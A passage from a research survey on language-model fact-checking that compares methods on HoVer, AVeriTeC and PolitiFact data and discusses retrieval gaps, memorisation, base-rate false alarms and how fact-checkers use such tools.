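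ReflectFact therefore adds two checks. In the first, the model reviews the result of a reasoning step, with a reminder that the step is part of a fact-check, and redoes the step if something is inconsistent. In the second, the model answers a question again without the evidence. If the answer doesn't change, it may have come from memory, so the model must answer once more and quote the sentence that supports its answer.

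Most of the benefit comes from these checks rather than from splitting the claims. Without the first check, macro-F1 on four-hop claims falls from 73.7 to 70.0, only about one point above the single prompt. HiSS, a 2023 method that splits claims without such checks, does worse than the single prompt at every hop count.

### Searching again after each hop

The next table covers systems that work with retrieved evidence. They use different models and metrics and are sometimes tested on different claims, so even these scores cannot be used to rank the systems.

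| System | Model | Claims | Metric | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR-FV | BART | development set (4,000) | macro-F1 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 62.7 |
| Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate | DeepSeek-Coder | split and number not stated | macro-F1 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| SCM-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | split and number not stated | accuracy | 73.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 |

MRR-FV searches again after each hop. Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *MRR-FV*, presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. For the Ford Fusion claim, a first search on the claim's own words could find the article on the 1997 CART season, but probably not the article on Carpentier, whom the claim doesn't name. The system would continue as follows:

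1. It joins the sentence naming Carpentier as the best newcomer to the claim.
2. A "query compressor" rewrites the two as one short query, which can now include Carpentier's name.
3. A second model writes out the next piece of evidence word by word. At each word it can only choose a continuation that exists in the collection of candidate sentences, so it can't invent evidence.
4. The system adds the new sentence and repeats the process.

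Baleen, the 2021 system, also searches in rounds. MRR-FV's evidence F1 is about one point higher than Baleen's, at 82.4 for two hops, 83.6 for three and 81.2 for four. Its evidence F1 therefore hardly falls as claims get longer, yet its verdicts get much worse. One likely reason is that a longer claim offers more chances to miss something essential. Suppose a search finds each necessary sentence with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others. It then finds all the evidence for a claim that needs two sentences, or four, with a probability of

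0.82² ≈ 0.67 and 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45

Zheng and colleagues designed the compressor to stop queries from drifting away from the claim. The cosine similarity between query and claim, which is 1 for an exact match in meaning, falls from 0.85 to 0.79 by the third round with the compressor, and to 0.71 without it. But higher similarity isn't always better, because the query has to move away from the claim's wording to find Carpentier's article. The ablation on FEVER is better evidence for the compressor, although the compressor raises test accuracy on that dataset by less than one point.

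MRR-FV's lead over earlier language-model methods is also uncertain. On four-hop claims, it scores 2.4 points above FOLK, a 2023 method that turns a claim into logical statements and checks each one. FOLK's tests used samples of 100 claims, so its score has a standard error of almost five points.

MRR-FV is built on BART, a small model from 2020. Larger models can search in rounds with instructions alone. The HoVer prompts in *C-Evolve* (2025) tell GPT-4.1 mini to summarise the first passages, write a query for information still missing from the summary, and search again. *AgentGrad* (2026) uses a similar HoVer system to test automatic ways of improving prompts.

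### When splitting adds errors

*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) argues that splitting a claim can do harm when the evidence comes from a search. In its example, a claim describes an actor from the film *East/West*, and a splitting method links this actor to an unrelated person, John Hanson, so every later step looks for evidence about the wrong man.

The system verifies each claim without splitting it into parts. It looks up to three names from the claim, condenses the search results into one paragraph, and prompts the model for a verdict and a confidence score. If the confidence is below 0.90, the model goes through its reasoning again. With the same model and search settings, the system beats BiDeV by 1.5 to 2.1 points. On two-hop claims, however, FOLK scores higher than this system, at 71.8 to 69.3.

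This does not necessarily conflict with the ReflectFact results. With gold evidence, the text normally contains the answer to each question. With search results, a question about "the actor" may have several plausible answers, and the model can pick the wrong one. Keeping the claim whole can also leave out a necessary search. For the Ford Fusion claim, a search limited to the names in the claim would look up the car and the racing season but not Carpentier.

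BiDeV's results also show why gold and retrieved evidence need separate tables. It scores 80.1, 74.6 and 70.0 on two, three and four hops with gold evidence and GPT-4o mini, but 67.9, 62.0 and 58.9 with retrieved evidence and DeepSeek-Coder. The change of model may explain part of the gap, but if both sets of scores were in one ranking, a reader could mistake them for two methods of very different quality.

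*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which GPT-4o chooses where to search. GPT-4o first follows links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who directed which film, and searches the web if it needs more evidence. On 1,332 HoVer claims, the full system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two labels) is 72.8% in the paper's main results and 69.8% in a later comparison. The paper does not explain the difference. In the later comparison, balanced accuracy is 56.3% with the knowledge graph alone and 66.2% with the web alone.

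On HoVer, 74.1% of this system's wrong verdicts came after it had used all its permitted steps and had to answer. On FEVER, 4.6% did, and stopping too early was a more common problem.

### Rewarding a chain of reasoning

The third system in the table, SCM-GRPO, is the method that Bu and colleagues published in May 2026. The graph of reasoning that its model writes for the Ford Fusion claim could have three pieces of evidence and two conclusions:

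- U1: Ford introduced the Fusion for model year 2006.
- U2: Carpentier was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season.
- U3: Carpentier drives a Fusion in the Sprint Cup Series.
- V1, from U2 and U3: the 1997 Rookie of the Year drives a Fusion in the series.
- V2, from U1 and V1: the claim is supported.

Training has two stages. First, the model learns to imitate graphs that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote for training claims. Bu and colleagues discarded 96 of the 10,539 graphs because they ended in the wrong verdict. That error rate, under 1%, is surprisingly low, since smaller Qwen3 models without this training got at least 30% of the claims wrong on every part of HoVer and EX-FEVER. The paper does not explain why the larger model did so well.

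In the second stage, the model writes several graphs for the same claim, and each one receives a reward:

R = R(correct verdict) + βₛ R(structure) + βₗ R(length)

The structure reward depends on how many more pieces of evidence than conclusions the graph has (one more in the example), and the target length was 80 to 160 tokens in the best run. Training then compares each graph with the others in its group:

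advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four graphs end in the right verdict and the other rewards are equal, those two have an advantage of about +1 and the other two have about −1, so the model becomes more likely to write graphs like the ones with the right verdict.

These rewards only loosely track sound reasoning. HoVer has two verdicts, so a random guess earns the largest reward half the time. The structure reward counts statements regardless of whether they are true or relevant. Bu and colleagues report that over 95% of the graphs are structurally valid, which means that each conclusion cites earlier statements as its source, even if it doesn't follow from them.

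The second stage also adds little. It raises accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4% in one comparison and from 69.2% to 70.4% in another. Without the structure reward, accuracy falls from 75.4% to 74.3%. That drop is probably two claims, because every accuracy in this test matches a whole number of claims out of 171. The imitation stage seems to matter far more, because untrained Qwen3-8B scores only 48 to 58% on HoVer, and asking it to write such graphs without training does not improve its overall accuracy.

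Yang, He and colleagues (2026) take a more direct approach in *From Verdict to Process*. They train one model to split claims, search, answer questions and give the verdict, and they reward each stage separately. If the stage rewards measure quality well, a correct verdict reached by luck gets a lower total reward than one that follows from good intermediate steps.

### Why models miss evidence

A verdict can be wrong because the search failed to return the evidence or because the model misused the evidence it had. Two studies from 2026 separate these causes on multi-hop questions, which are similar to HoVer's claims because HoVer was developed from such questions.

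Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, found that the most common problem was that the model never searched for evidence the search tool could have returned. For example, a model may be asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the model may mistake William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, for the publisher and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage.

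The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a checklist of open sub-questions but did not change the search tool or the documents, so any additional evidence it found must already have been available. On 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the number of wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234.

The total number of wrong answers fell much less, from 551 to 533. (The paper also reports 50.2% accuracy with the checklist, which would mean 498 wrong answers.) Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and refusals to answer rose from 7% to 13%. Part of the rise in reasoning errors is due to measurement, because the checklist records when a model marks a question as settled too early and the earlier system did not. Even so, finding more evidence did not guarantee that the model would use it well.

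In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models and one Ministral model all the evidence needed to answer 866 questions, so the models did not have to search for it. People examined the 2,598 responses and found that the models still got 484 answers wrong. In 132 of these, the evidence or earlier steps supported every step of the reasoning, but the reasoning as a whole did not establish the answer.

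For example, Qwen3-8B was asked whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but then wrongly answered *Please Give*. In other cases, a model reasoned correctly about a different question from the one it was given.

Software that compares each statement with the evidence rarely catches responses whose steps are sound but fail to establish the answer. The best of three such programs caught 11% of these responses when set to wrongly flag at most 5% of good ones. A separate check of whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer caught 43%. This matters for systems like ReflectFact, because a model can answer every sub-question correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

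Models also invent facts, even when given gold evidence. In a sample of 40 ReflectFact errors, 33 arose when the model split the claim and answered the questions, and 24 of those 33 involved invented facts.

### Do more roles or larger models help?

Systems with several steps or roles make many more model calls than a single prompt does, so a fair test has to compare them with other ways of using the same amount of computation. In November 2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues) made this comparison on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, not HoVer. Every system received the same annotated evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and chose among four verdicts, including "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

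In the system of roles called a Tribunal, one model proposes findings for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. Both must quote the evidence, and ordinary software checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing what the proposer said it showed. The software derives a verdict from the findings that pass, or abstains if none pass.

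| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Single judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| Single judge, 27 billion parameters, same model family | 156 |
| Vote of five readings by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| Smaller judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal alone did badly because it abstained on almost half of the claims. As a second opinion, it helped the smaller judge about as much as four more readings did, at a similar cost. The vote gained ten claims and the Tribunal gained nine, too few for either figure to be very precise. ReflectFact's lead over a single prompt might also shrink if it were compared with repeated readings by GPT-4o mini, a comparison the paper did not include.

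The larger judge was less accurate because it declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide. Using a larger model as the auditor didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable either. These results come from open models of moderate size and from a sample with extra claims whose evidence is conflicting or insufficient. They show that a larger model isn't automatically better at this task, but the largest models might still do better.

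When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the judges and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because a model can have learned the answer during training.

### What models already know

HoVer's evidence comes from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in the training data of every large language model. Gong and colleagues also asked models to judge their 1,332 HoVer claims without evidence. Since the two labels are equally common in this sample, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

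| Model, no evidence | Balanced accuracy on HoVer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% |

The best scores from current language models are close to the 63.7% that BERT reached from the claims alone. Unlike BERT, these models were not trained on HoVer for the test, so they probably relied more on information from their earlier training.

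These scores may underestimate the models' knowledge. In the same study, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 55.3% on FEVER without evidence. In *ContextClaim* (2026), it had a macro-F1 of 88.7 on 6,666 FEVER claims, also without evidence. The samples and metrics differ, but both studies use two labels, and a gap of more than 30 points suggests that the prompt or the handling of the answers greatly affects the scores. GPT-4o's score on HoVer could also be too low for this reason.

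Adding context from Wikipedia raised GPT-4o's score in *ContextClaim* by less than one point, to 89.3, so that score alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o checks claims well against Wikipedia. The closest comparison for HoVer is between GPT-4o's 63.8% without evidence and its 69.8% or 72.8% on the same claims with Gong and colleagues' search system.

A model may also have memorised the test, because HoVer's development set and its labels have been public since 2020. Models score only modestly without evidence, so there is no sign that they simply recall the labels, but they might still do so for some claims.

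Memorized facts can also lower a model's score. A model trained on text showing that Carpentier's career ended long ago could reasonably reject the claim that he "currently" drives a Ford Fusion, and HoVer would count that as an error.

Comparing methods that use the same model and claims is more informative than looking at a single high score. ReflectFact and the single prompt both draw on GPT-4o mini's memory, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them, though some prompts may elicit more of that memory than others.

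### Old PolitiFact claims

Memorisation may be a bigger problem for LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. A PolitiFact article contains the claim, the evidence and the rating, so a model trained on it could repeat the rating without using the evidence. Nobody seems to have published language-model results on either dataset since the start of 2025, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The closest result is on LIAR-RAW, a related dataset of PolitiFact claims. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) reports macro-F1 scores of only 0.22 to 0.30 for five families of open models after fine-tuning. Smaller models did better when trained on justifications written by language models. The best of them scored about 0.54, which is 29% above the strongest earlier result of 0.42.

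*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on up to 12,306 PolitiFact claims. The models received the claim and its origin in one condition, and summaries of relevant articles as well in another. The study concluded that models need such selected material to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason at length and search the web. This suggests that the models had not reliably memorised PolitiFact's ratings.

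Models can still score higher by recalling ratings from their training data, especially for famous claims that many websites repeat. LIAR-New, a collection of PolitiFact claims from after 2021, was meant to reduce this problem. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 200 of its claims without evidence, with all ratings merged into two groups. The model's balanced accuracy was 60.1%. But models trained after these claims appeared may also have been trained on the PolitiFact articles that rate them.

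## Do good benchmark scores justify trusting automated checks against misinformation?

Good scores on HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop do not justify letting a system decide by itself what is misinformation. In all three datasets, someone has already chosen the claim and decided which sources are reliable. In the two political datasets, a journalist has also written up the evidence. On tests closer to real fact-checking, the winning systems found adequate evidence and gave the right verdict for 33% to 63% of claims. These rates are too low for automatic decisions, although such systems can still save human fact-checkers time.

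### What real checking adds

The claims that fact-checkers choose to check are not a random sample of what people say. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych report in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact selected in 2021 were True or Mostly True. A system monitoring a social network would probably process a much larger share of accurate statements, along with jokes, opinions and predictions that nobody can check.

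The next task is searching for evidence, which HoVer limits to Wikipedia and PolitiHop to a single article. The open web is larger and messier. For a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites, the organisers gathered an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim but got readable text from only 593 (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

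A checker also has to judge the sources. When Glockner and colleagues read the search results for 100 false or misleading claims, they found text that supported the claim in 40 cases. In 35 of these, the supporting text was itself misinformation, and in the other five, the claim had become true after someone made it. A system that only compares the claim with the text would accept the misinformation and answer "supported". The three datasets don't test whether a system can judge sources, because they treat Wikipedia and PolitiFact as trustworthy.

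### Does evidence against a false claim exist yet?

New rumours pose a further problem, because nobody has published a fact-check of them. Glockner and colleagues argue that evidence against a new false claim often doesn't exist in a form that current systems can use.

One example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If this were true, reliable news outlets would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers instead traced the claim to the belief that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and rejected the claim because that belief was false.

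Glockner and colleagues call evidence "global" if it rules out a claim regardless of the claimant's reasons for making it. Official statistics, for instance, can disprove the claim that the poorest Americans gained most in the 1980s. Other evidence only undermines the claimant's reasons, so a checker has to know those reasons before using it.

Another example is the false claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the real protest was about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest does not contradict the claim, because both protests could have taken place. It refutes the claim only if the checker knows that the two descriptions refer to the same event. A system that has only the claim's wording cannot match them without first establishing that the claim is false, which is what the match was needed to show.

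To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues examined 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had rejected. They set aside 25 that required other skills, such as spotting a manipulated image, and sorted the rest by the fact-checkers' main method.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasons did not support it | 35 | 47% |
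| Traced it to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Found evidence that rules it out directly | 20 | 27% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 | 1% |

They conclude that the usual kind of system could refute only about a quarter of these claims, even in theory. The sample is small, so the 27% figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. The figure also reflects how the fact-checkers argued, not what other evidence they could have found. A fact-checker who refuted a claim by tracing its source had no need to look for statistics that would also have disproved it.

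AVeriTeC offers a partial test of the argument, because its annotators could use only web pages that existed before the claim. They wrote the evidence as questions and answers, and a second annotator had to reach the same verdict from these alone. About 72% of the claims in the 2025 test set are labelled "refuted", so evidence against a false claim often exists before the claim is made. However, the annotators had read the fact-checking article and knew what to look for, and the organisers discarded claims on which the annotators still disagreed after a second round.

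Akhtar and colleagues report a small experiment on 20 AVeriTeC claims. Searching for the claim's own words found complete evidence for six claims, questions written by a language model found it for nine, and the annotators' questions found it for 16. The strongest version of the counter-evidence argument seems too pessimistic, because the evidence often exists. But a system that starts from the claim's wording will often fail to find it.

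A system could escape this circle by using the claim's context, as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it could open the original post, follow its links and find out where a picture first appeared. Language models that can browse the web are better suited to this than the systems of 2022, which mostly compared texts.

The same paper surveys 16 datasets. In six, people or software created or reworded the false claims, so evidence against them is easy to find. HoVer is not in the survey, but its altered Wikipedia claims are of this kind. The other ten use real misinformation, but none has evidence that is both sufficient for the verdict and free of information from later fact-checks. LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop have sufficient evidence, but it comes from the fact-checking article that gives the verdict.

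### AVeriTeC and its competitions

AVeriTeC was designed to meet both conditions. In one of its claims, from November 2020, the American congressman Morgan Griffith said that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The other verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

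There have been three competitions so far. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The second, in 2025, required openly available models that could run on one graphics card and check a claim within a minute. The third moved to claims that combine text and images, as Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. In all three, organisers supplied a large collection of web pages for each claim and used a form of joint score, in which a verdict earned credit only if the system's evidence was also good enough.

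| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,215, text | 1,000, text | 352, text and images |
| Share labelled "refuted" | 64% | 72% | 78% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Winner | 63% | 33% | 55% |
| Winner on "not enough evidence" | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Winner on "conflicting evidence" | 19% | 6% | 29% |

The 2025 entries had to use much smaller models, and the organisers had changed how they scored evidence, so the drop from 63% to 33% does not mean that systems got worse.

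In 2024, a program scored a system's evidence by comparing its wording with the annotators' wording. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and human ratings. One piece of evidence scored well because its wording was similar to the annotators', even though its numbers contradicted theirs. The winning score may also be too high because, for some claims, the supplied web pages included articles in which fact-checkers had already judged the claim.

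The 2025 competition used a language model to split the annotators' evidence into single facts and count how many the system had found. The resulting score correlated better with human ratings of how fully the system's evidence covered the annotators', at about 0.40. On the 2026 image claims, a similar method's correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. These scores are therefore rough estimates of how well systems find evidence, and a system can lose points for sound evidence that the annotators did not use.

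The low scores on the two unusual verdicts are partly due to small numbers, because the 2026 test has only about 21 claims with too little evidence and seven with conflicting evidence. But the problem is more general. When people rating the evidence in 2025 judged that a system didn't have enough for a verdict, a cautious fact-checker would have kept looking or published nothing, but the system had answered "supported" or "refuted" 70% of the time, which fits 26 cases out of 37.

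The choice of model explains only part of the results. The 2026 winner used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second-placed team finished within a percentage point of it using the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A team using GPT-5.1 scored only 35%. The winner also re-collected text from pages the organisers' software had failed to read, which added 24% more text about the claims' wording. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but they would still need access to the right pages.

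Models could also score higher by remembering information from their training data. The most widely used model in 2025, Qwen3, probably had training data up to March of that year, after the last test claim. In 2026, only 22 test claims were newer than the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The winning system did better on these (16 of 22) than on the older ones (176 of 330), so there is no sign that memory helped it. The organisers suggest it did better because evidence about recent events is easier to find.

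The evidence in a benchmark can also be newer than the claim it is used to check. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that search engines can return newer pages even when a user restricts the results to earlier ones, so a dataset's makers may not notice the later information. That study sorts a benchmark's evidence by whether anyone could have known it when the claim appeared. *LiveFact* (2026) instead adds new events every month, supplies evidence from before and after each one, and tests whether a model answers "Ambiguous" while too little is known.

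### Political claims with and without web search

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran a larger test on political claims from PolitiFact's archive. Language models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they lacked information. The main comparison covers models from 2024 and early 2025, tested on 6,137 claims.

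Without search, standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored at most 0.06 higher on average, and one of them did worse than its standard version. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. It did not help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a source.

The best results came from "curated context", summaries of PolitiFact articles that a program picked for their similarity to the claim. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 with nine summaries. Across all models, the summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%.

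However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, and the summary for the claim itself was among the top six for 98% of the claims. The model mainly had to pick out the right summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' key limitation is access to the right information, not their reasoning, but the experiment can't establish this because copying a rating takes little reasoning. A fairer test would give the models the facts from each article without its verdict.

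Existing fact-checks probably explain much of the gain from web search as well. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers. A new rumour would have no such article, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news.

Most of the other sources that the GPT models cited had high reliability ratings, but their audiences leaned left, judging by which Twitter users shared them. This lean could come from the model, from the search engine, or from a link between reliability and political leaning among the available sources. It could make some readers distrust even correct verdicts.

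Search behaviour differs widely between models. In *CommunityFact* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash cited at least one web page in 99% of its answers, while GPT-5-nano did so in 53%. A citation gives readers something to check, but it doesn't show that the page is reliable or supports the verdict.

### When most claims are true

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if few of the claims it checks are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform runs 10,000 claims through a checker that is equally accurate on true and false claims, and that 5% of the claims, or 500, are false.

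| | Right 80% of the time | Right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it flags | 400 of 500 | 485 of 500 |
| True claims it flags | 1,900 of 9,500 | 285 of 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17% | 63% |

At 80% accuracy, more than four out of five flags land on true claims. The general formula is

share of correct flags = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

where p is the share of claims that are false and a is the checker's accuracy.

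Benchmark scores don't show this problem because so many of the claims in benchmarks are false. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, about 72% of claims are labeled "refuted". If all the others were true, 91% of the flags from the same 80% checker would be correct. The checker would be just as accurate on the platform, but most of its flags there would be wrong.

A platform that treated HoVer's merged label, "not supported", as "false" would also flag true statements when the search found no evidence for them.

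The same example looks better if people make the final decision. They would have to read 2,300 flagged claims instead of 10,000, and these would include four fifths of the false ones. A checker that is far too unreliable to remove posts can still be useful for choosing which posts people review. The remaining 100 false claims would go unnoticed unless someone also checked a sample of the unflagged claims.

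### What wrong checks do to readers

If a platform shows the verdicts to its users, the harm depends on how people react to them. In 2024, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues published an experiment in which people judged news headlines with the help of fact-checks from a language model. According to a summary by Pavlíček and colleagues, the fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Even an answer of "unsure" influenced them.

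Fact-checks can produce no improvement on average even if the correct ones help readers, because the wrong ones may mislead them. In their later work on PolitiFact claims, DeVerna and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging headlines. Each of the 1,900 wrong flags in the example above could therefore lead someone to doubt a true statement.

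Explanations do not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues describe another experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. Passages retrieved by a search were safer, probably because an explanation gives only one side's reasoning, while readers can notice that a passage concerns a different year or person. But a passage can come from an unreliable website, so readers need to see its source.

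These experiments tested older models. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers, but it could also write more convincing explanations for those that remain. Measuring the net effect requires new tests with readers, not just benchmark scores.

### What fact-checkers need and how they use AI

In *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein found that professional fact-checkers wanted explanations whose steps they could repeat and verify. In Pavlíček and colleagues' summary of such requirements, an explanation should name the evidence behind the verdict and make clear what is uncertain or missing.

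The benchmarks measure only part of what fact-checkers need. A joint score rewards a system for finding evidence, but a fact-checker also needs to know how the system searched and which sources it rejected. HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop give no credit for pointing out a gap in the evidence. AVeriTeC does, through its label for insufficient evidence, but this is one of the two labels on which systems perform worst.

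Akhtar and colleagues limited the 2025 competition to modest hardware partly because fact-checking organisations have little money and name cost as a major reason for adopting or rejecting a tool. They also warn that AVeriTeC and the systems built for it are unsuitable for fully automated content moderation, because the verdicts depend on the evidence annotators happened to find and on the views of annotators and journalists.

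Organisations are already using such tools. Snopes has tested a chatbot, FactBot, and DeVerna and colleagues note that professional groups are trying out language models despite little evidence that they are reliable enough for political claims. Researchers have also developed ways to use language models in Community Notes, where users of the social network X add context to posts. Millions of people ask ordinary chatbots whether something is true. DeVerna and colleagues measured the models' verdicts but not what people went on to believe or share, so their results can't show whether these uses reduce misinformation.

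Many earlier systems were not built for use against misinformation. Kumar, Garg and colleagues write in *Entailed Opinion Matters* that existing systems are not accurate enough to deploy.

The best argument for automation is the amount of work it could take over. The winner of the 2025 competition needed an average of 54 seconds per claim on one graphics card. DeVerna and colleagues collected 25,224 PolitiFact checks, covering the site's first 17 years. At that speed, the winning system could process the same number in about 16 days:

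25,224 × 53.67 seconds ≈ 15.7 days

The time doesn't include collecting web pages, which the organisers had done in advance, and the system met the competition's standard for only a third of the claims. Still, a fact-checker could start from its list of sources instead of searching from scratch. If the sources were useless, the fact-checker would lose a few minutes, whereas a wrong verdict published automatically could reach thousands of readers.

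Matching repeated rumours to existing fact-checks is an even better use of automation. When DeVerna and colleagues searched their collection of summaries, the matching PolitiFact article was among the first three results for 96% of claims. They searched with PolitiFact's own wording, so a rephrased or translated rumour would be harder to match. But when the match succeeds, a moderator or reader can see a journalist's research at once, and the system does not have to judge the claim itself.
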